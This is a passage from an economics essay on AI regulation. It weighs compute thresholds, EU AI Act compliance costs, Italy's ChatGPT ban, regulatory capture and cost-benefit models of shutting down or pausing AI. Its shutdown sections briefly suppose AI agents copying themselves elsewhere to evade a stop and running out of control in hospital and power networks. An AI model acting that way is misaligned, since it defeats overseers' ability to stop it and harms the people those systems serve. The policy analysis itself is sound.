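Compute thresholds are easier to avoid, because a developer decides in advance how large a training run will be. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ could avoid the law by cutting the run by about a tenth, probably with little loss of quality. The leading companies are unlikely to shrink a model drastically while their competitors don't, so mostly developers near the threshold would do this. Such small cuts would do little harm to innovation. They are a greater worry for safety, because a model just below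 the threshold is about as dangerous as one just above it.

The research-spending test in California's November report could give a company near the threshold a reason to spend less on research. Lawmakers can reduce all these problems by phasing duties in as a company grows.

### What the AI Act may cost

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance might add another €3,000 to €7,500. Human oversight would cost the organisation using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

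The oversight figure looks low. At €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours a year, or less than an hour per working day. That may be enough for a system that makes a few decisions a week, but it would not pay for a loan officer who reviews applications all day. If the estimate is right, many organisations will provide very little oversight. Providing the oversight that the Act seems to require would cost them more.

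The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, gave much higher figures. It said the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, and that a small company could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied that the Center had misread their numbers.

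The €400,000 figure is roughly the sum of the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system (about €330,000) and the cost of maintaining it for a year (about €71,000). Many companies already have such a system, and a company that builds one can use it for all its products. CEPS also objected that the total included high-risk compliance costs for far too many systems. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

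CEPS is right about the typical company, and the €31 billion total is not credible. But a start-up with no quality system, whose only product is hiring software, might well face a bill closer to €400,000 than to €7,000. Critics of regulation worry about this kind of company. All these figures are forecasts made before the EU added rules for general-purpose models and changed other parts of the Act.

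It is too early to measure the Act's main effects convincingly, because the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Investors can react to a law before it applies, but *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that the GDPR affected venture deals much less between its adoption and its start date than afterwards. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face for signs of how developers were responding and found that they rarely mention the Act. Of those who do, some claim to comply, some pass responsibility to whoever uses the model, and others say the Act doesn't apply to them. These mentions are weak evidence about costs, since a developer may comply without mentioning the law or leave Europe without announcing it.

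The postponement gives the EU a chance to avoid the weakness of the GDPR studies. National authorities could start recording now how many companies sell high-risk systems, how often they release new versions and what they spend on compliance. Researchers could then compare companies just inside the high-risk category with similar ones just outside it.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Privacy law has delayed some AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, at least partly because Ireland's data-protection regulator complained that it had too little information about the chatbot.

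At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The order in effect shut down ChatGPT in Italy, where OpenAI blocked access for four weeks. The service returned with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured software developers' output, using records from more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half relative to the other developers' over the first two working days, then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy looked for and used tools that get around internet blocks.

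This is better evidence about shutdowns than the app or venture studies. It suggests that an abrupt stop disrupts work at first and that skilled people adapt quickly. But they adapted partly by evading the order, which would have been impossible if the model's developer had switched it off everywhere. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, so few organisations probably depended on it heavily.

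### When large developers ask for rules

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry has much more at stake in its own regulation than any ordinary voter does, so it lobbies harder and often gets rules that keep competitors out.

AI developers have given critics some reason to be suspicious of their support for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license powerful AI models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, when it was already publishing a safety policy much like the one the law requires. The law therefore added little to Anthropic's costs, and more to those of any large competitor without such a policy.

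A company can also want a rule for commercial reasons other than keeping competitors out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses an economic model of a company that supplies an AI model and the firms that adapt it for their customers. The amount each chooses to spend on safety can differ from what would be best for the industry as a whole. A careful developer might therefore support a common standard so that it can spend money on safety without losing customers to a careless competitor. In the paper's model, a standard that is too strict may drive the supplier out of the market.

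Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can examine the details of what it supports. A developer that mainly wants protection would favour rules that apply to every new entrant, since large companies can afford them most easily. A sincere one should accept an exemption for small firms, tell officials the same thing in private as in public, follow the rule before it becomes law, and keep supporting it even when it delays the developer's own next model. California is a good place to check. A developer that supports independent audits but opposes letting the state choose the auditor probably cares more about appearing to be scrutinised than about the scrutiny itself.

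Anthropic's support for SB 53 passes some of these tests, because the law's main duties fall only on large developers and Anthropic had already been doing much of what it requires voluntarily. Its support doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a law that stopped it from releasing something.

So far, industry pressure seems to have weakened AI laws more often than it has made them hard on newcomers. SB 53 lost its compulsory audits during negotiations, and New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Weakening a law this way is also regulatory capture, but it supports writing stronger rules rather than having none. A rule that benefits large firms also isn't necessarily one they wanted. Google and Facebook gained relative to their rivals after the GDPR, which large technology companies had lobbied to weaken.

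### Whether rules can encourage innovation

In the 1990s Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, argued that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more innovative. A factory forced to cut pollution may discover that it has been wasting expensive chemicals. His claim is known as the Porter hypothesis. Its weak version is that regulation leads companies to invent more of whatever the rules call for. Its strong version is that those inventions save or earn so much that companies end up better off than without the rules.

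The weak version has fairly good support. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their environmental costs rose, but did not clearly obtain more patents. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre later studied the EU's carbon market, which covers only plants above a certain size. They compared regulated companies with similar ones outside it and found that the market increased regulated companies' low-carbon patents by as much as 10% without reducing their other patents. Evidence for the strong version is mixed. If saving chemicals were profitable, many managers would probably have noticed without a regulator's help.

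Technology regulation also shows signs of the weak effect. Websites' use of privacy-related vendors more than doubled after the GDPR, according to Johnson and colleagues. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle AI ethics and safety, reports that staff often win money for this work by pointing to current or expected laws. This argument works best in companies that already have strong legal departments, so small firms may respond less. More spending also doesn't guarantee results, because a company can meet a legal duty with a lot of paperwork and very little research.

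A shutdown law might steer research in a useful direction. Developers who had to be able to stop thousands of agents safely would have a reason to study how an agent can hand over unfinished work, and hospitals would want that ability even if no shutdown were ever ordered. A rule that required only a written plan would give developers much less reason to do this research.

Supporters also argue that rules build trust and replace conflicting laws with a single one. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) lists legal certainty for investors and a single European market among the AI Act's goals, but that doesn't show the Act will achieve them. The GDPR was also meant to harmonise national laws, yet national regulators still enforce it differently, and 21 of 30 said they didn't have enough staff, money or equipment. If the GDPR made people trust new apps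 more, that wasn't enough to stop use of those apps from falling. A single federal law in the United States would still make compliance simpler for developers if one agency enforced it.

### From privacy rules to off-switches

The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' data, from Google to a student with a weather app. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to only a few companies, none of which would abandon its business over the cost of maintaining an off-switch. The fall in new apps is therefore a poor guide to how many advanced models those companies would release.

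The costs also arise at different times. The GDPR reduced some companies' income every day by limiting what they could do with data. In the survey of German developers, 38% of those who relied on advertising reported a loss of revenue. A shutdown duty costs little until somebody uses it, but could then cost a great deal.

Most of that cost might fall on companies that the law doesn't cover. A start-up that sells a medical assistant built on someone else's model would lose its product if the government stopped the model. Its investors might demand a higher return, or prefer a start-up in a country where they thought a shutdown was less likely. Similar uncertainty seems to have driven American investors away from European data companies. Clear rules on when officials may stop a model and how service resumes would reduce this uncertainty. Thierer's warning that American rules could help Chinese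 rivals is more plausible for companies that build on others' models than for the models' developers.

The risk of shutdown orders could either reduce or increase competition among AI developers. After the GDPR, websites kept the vendors that seemed safest legally, and hospitals might similarly choose the largest developers because they trust them to handle a shutdown order well. But a hospital worried about a shutdown also has a reason to keep a second supplier ready, and a smaller developer could win that contract.

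## When slowing or stopping is worth its cost

A shutdown that costs customers and investors a great deal can still be worthwhile if the harm it prevents is large and likely enough. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such choices, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to the early twentieth century. Suppose a council can pay to grit the roads tonight or risk accidents on ice tomorrow. If gritting costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p, it is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

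### The threshold for a single shutdown

Suppose that stopping an AI model for three days would cost its developer and customers $0.6 billion, and that officials fear agents running on the model will do $30 billion of damage to hospitals and power networks. Stopping the model is worth the cost if the probability of that damage is above 0.6/30, or 2%. If the probability is 5%, the expected cost of leaving the model running is $1.5 billion, 2.5 times the cost of stopping it.

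The threshold would be 60% for a possible loss of $1 billion and 0.2% for one of $300 billion. An eighteen-day stop, as long as the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5, would cost $3.6 billion at the same daily rate and raise the original threshold to 12%. The calculation can also include deaths. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), so a thousand deaths would add $10 billion to the loss.

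The simple rule applies when the stop always works and does no harm of its own. But agents may already have copied themselves elsewhere, and a three-day stop won't prevent an attack on the tenth day unless engineers fix the fault during the stop. If the stop works with probability e and does further harm H, it is worth making when p is greater than (C + H)/(eL). In the example, if the stop has a 50% chance of working, the threshold is 4%. If it also does $0.9 billion of harm, perhaps by taking a tool away from the people who defend networks, the threshold rises to 10%.

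### False alarms and missed dangers

With thresholds this low, most correct decisions to stop a model will look like mistakes. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings, each with a 3% chance of a $30 billion loss, and order a fully effective three-day stop every time. The stops cost $60 billion in total and prevent about three disasters, which would have cost about $90 billion. The other 97 or so stops are false alarms. Officials who waited for a 10% chance would save the $60 billion but lose the $90 billion.

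Customers who lose access to a model in an unnecessary shutdown will complain, but nobody can identify the people a shutdown saved. This pressures officials to act too rarely. An official who expects blame for a disaster but bears none of the losses from a shutdown has an incentive to act too often.

False alarms also make later warnings less effective. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied this for weather warnings in *The boy who cried wolf*. If a fixed share of people ignore every warning, the best threshold is still C/L, because those people don't pay for protection either. But if each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next one, forecasters should wait for a higher probability before warning. Similarly, a hospital that has had four needless shutdowns might switch to an open-weight model that no official can stop.

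The triggers in California's report and the federal AI Kill Switch Act set a much higher bar than 2%. A high bar guards against abuse, but when the possible loss is $30 billion, it also rules out many stops that would be worth their cost.

A graduated response reduces this problem. Suppose officials could instead cut the agents off from outside tools for three days, at a cost of $30 million, and that doing so would prevent the disaster half the time. That is worth the cost if the probability of disaster is above 0.2%. A full stop that always works costs $570 million more and prevents the other half of the expected loss, so it is the better choice only if that probability is above 3.8%.

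| Probability of the $30 billion loss | Cheapest response on average |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Leave the model running |
| 0.2% to 3.8% | Cut off the agents' tools |
| Above 3.8% | Stop the model |

If officials have only an off-switch, they should stop the model at a probability of 3%. If they can also cut off its tools, they should do that instead, and can still order a full stop if they learn the next day that the danger is greater than they thought. The gentler measure therefore allows earlier action and avoids some full shutdowns.

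### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Governments face a similar choice about the pace of a whole technology, but they can learn about its dangers while they wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be dangerous, a disaster strikes at an unknown time, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable by then. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

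In a simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses. It depends on the damage δ (as a multiple of the new technology's output), the two growth rates g, and the discount rate ρ, which measures how much less people value output a year later.

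Waiting lowers μ, the probability that the new technology is dangerous, and increases the gain from switching to it, so sectors where less could go wrong should adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of danger, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that half the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

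A better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, while a short delay gives up little compared with its huge future benefits. This holds only if the damage is large, and even then not for every sector at every date. In the same example, the safest sectors should adopt the technology earlier if it grows faster, in about year 9 with growth of 3.8% and about year 18 with growth of 2.6%.

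The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Changing one input at a time in the faster-growing case gives these results:

| Change | Year by which every sector should have adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| A 10% chance of danger instead of 20% | 46 |
| A quarter of sectors get stuck instead of half | 47 |
| A discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | 32 |

Changing the discount rate by one percentage point has a larger effect here than halving the danger. The third row suggests that a working off-switch can be a reason to adopt AI faster, because it makes adoption easier to reverse. The example assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it started out 30% better, the safest sectors should adopt it at once.

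### Sector limits or a general tax

Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this, but a single rate for every sector can't change the order in which sectors adopt it. Suppose AI-generated disinformation would do enormous harm to a democracy and very little to the social media company that profits from it. Under a single tax rate, that company would still adopt AI before a factory that would bear all the damage from its own accidents.

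A different tax for each sector would solve the problem, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule also improves on leaving companies alone. It lets low-damage sectors choose freely whether to use the technology and bars the others from using it until a set date. This rule beats a general tax when the uses that most harm society do the least damage to their users, and combining the two is better still. If private and social damage rise together, a general tax is enough, provided regulators set it correctly.

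Later work also finds that taxes have limits. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a regulator can't observe how risky a developer thinks its own product is. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a controlled trial, then release or withdraw the product based on the trial's results. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know how developers will learn about the risks, and recommends a fixed tax with a hard limit on the number of experiments.

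### When people learn only by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger just as quickly if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm comes to light only through use, and that wider use reveals it sooner.

His model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and damage d if AI is harmful, which has probability μ. The second period counts for a fraction δ of the first. Full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and if it is, people can stop using it. Adoption is then worthwhile when

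b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

If the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and δ is 0.9, adoption without learning is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below 25%. With learning, it is worthwhile up to about 39%. At 30%, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 from the second, because it continues only if AI has proved safe.

Reversibility matters again. If nobody can undo adoption, the same payoffs favour caution for an optimist. At a 20% probability of harm, the best choice is to adopt about 69% of the way at first, whereas without learning it would be to adopt fully. A mild pessimist, who would otherwise not adopt at all, should adopt a little in order to learn. (These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's draft of January 2024, because some of its simplified formulas contain algebraic slips.)

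Gans is probably right about harms that depend on how millions of people behave. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. But before releasing a model, a laboratory can test whether it helps a novice make a pathogen. Early use is also a bad way to learn about a disaster that nobody would survive. His argument therefore supports releasing a chatbot to some schools before others, provided that somebody records the results, but it does not support publishing the weights of a model with untested biological skills.

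### Jones and the value of being richer

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g, say 10%, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. People should keep using AI until

v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If the yearly risk δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and it is worth using AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so people should stop using it at once.

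How long it takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, people should use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. Economists more often assume that the value falls faster. If risk aversion, a standard measure of how fast it falls, is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having run a 4% risk of extinction. At that level of risk aversion, well-being cannot rise above 7 on a scale where life today scores 6, however rich people become.

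A longer life doesn't lose value in the same way. In his second model, Jones treats the extinction risk as a single gamble and calculates the largest risk worth taking for 10% growth.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth only | AI also halves yearly mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In this model, halving mortality would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which is a very optimistic assumption. The calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, because extinction also prevents future generations from existing. Caring more about those generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90% if AI also lengthens people's lives and those of their descendants.

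Jones's model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but we can also use his numbers to estimate when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose adoption carries a 4% risk of extinction and risk aversion is 2. Waiting a year is worthwhile if safety research in that year cuts the risk by about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would also halve mortality, the research has to cut the risk by about 0.6 points, because some people would die while waiting. These are small reductions, so the case for a short pause can be strong even when the case for never adopting AI is weak. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of Jones's work, also considers pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, its author found that some pauses were worthwhile.

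Society can also spend money on safety without stopping anything. In his 2025 paper, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting the benefits to future generations. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

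### When one country holds back

If one country restrains its developers, the risk may move abroad, which economists call leakage. If four-fifths of the danger moves to a foreign developer, the domestic stop prevents only a fifth of the expected loss, and the threshold rises from the original 2% to 10%. If the foreign developer is more careless, the stop may increase the danger.

Restricting one model is likely to cause leakage when criminals misuse an ability that several models share, because they can switch to another. Leakage is much less likely when one company's agents are out of control in a hospital network, since stopping them doesn't cause a foreign company's agents to break in. Rules against a discriminatory hiring system likewise protect local applicants whatever other countries do. Restraint by the leader can also slow followers that depend on copying it.

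The hardest case is a race for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. Critics of a moratorium say that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this claim in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause for safety, and a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both.

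If the countries are equally capable and both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. One that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to about 82%. Whether that is worth the risk depends on C, the cost of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. The formula for pausing when the rival also pauses is

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 85%. B measures how much speed a country gains by racing, and P is its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A second formula gives the point at which a country should pause even if its rival races.

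| Assumptions, with equal capability | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Winner gets a smaller advantage | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both countries race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections would help most in this range. Above 8.9, a country should pause even if the other does not. A government that put C at 10, judging a catastrophe to be ten times as bad as winning is good, would therefore have a selfish reason to stop first.

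The model is a useful answer to the claim that racing is always rational, but it makes pausing look easier than it would be. A country that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a complete ban. The countries also choose only once and agree about how bad a catastrophe would be. A country that is behind has more reason to race, and may do so while the leader pauses. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

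Governments may also overestimate what they gain by dropping rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race leads countries to weaken regulation at home and agree to very little with each other, and questions whether this makes them safer. If a country drops its testing rules and its rival does the same, neither gains a lead and both have systems that are less thoroughly tested.

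### Where the numbers come from

None of these models uses a measured probability of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the 10% median estimate from a survey of AI experts to allow for misuse that falls short of extinction. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after reviewing surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet in his model people should use AI for decades if the risk is 1% and stop immediately if it is 2%.

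Other inputs are easier to measure. Drills can show how often a shutdown works, and hospitals can record what they lose when a model is unavailable for an hour. Better figures won't settle a disagreement about the danger, but some decisions don't require agreement. In the $30 billion example, officials who put the probability at 0.5% and 5% disagree about stopping the model, but both should prefer cutting off its tools to doing nothing.
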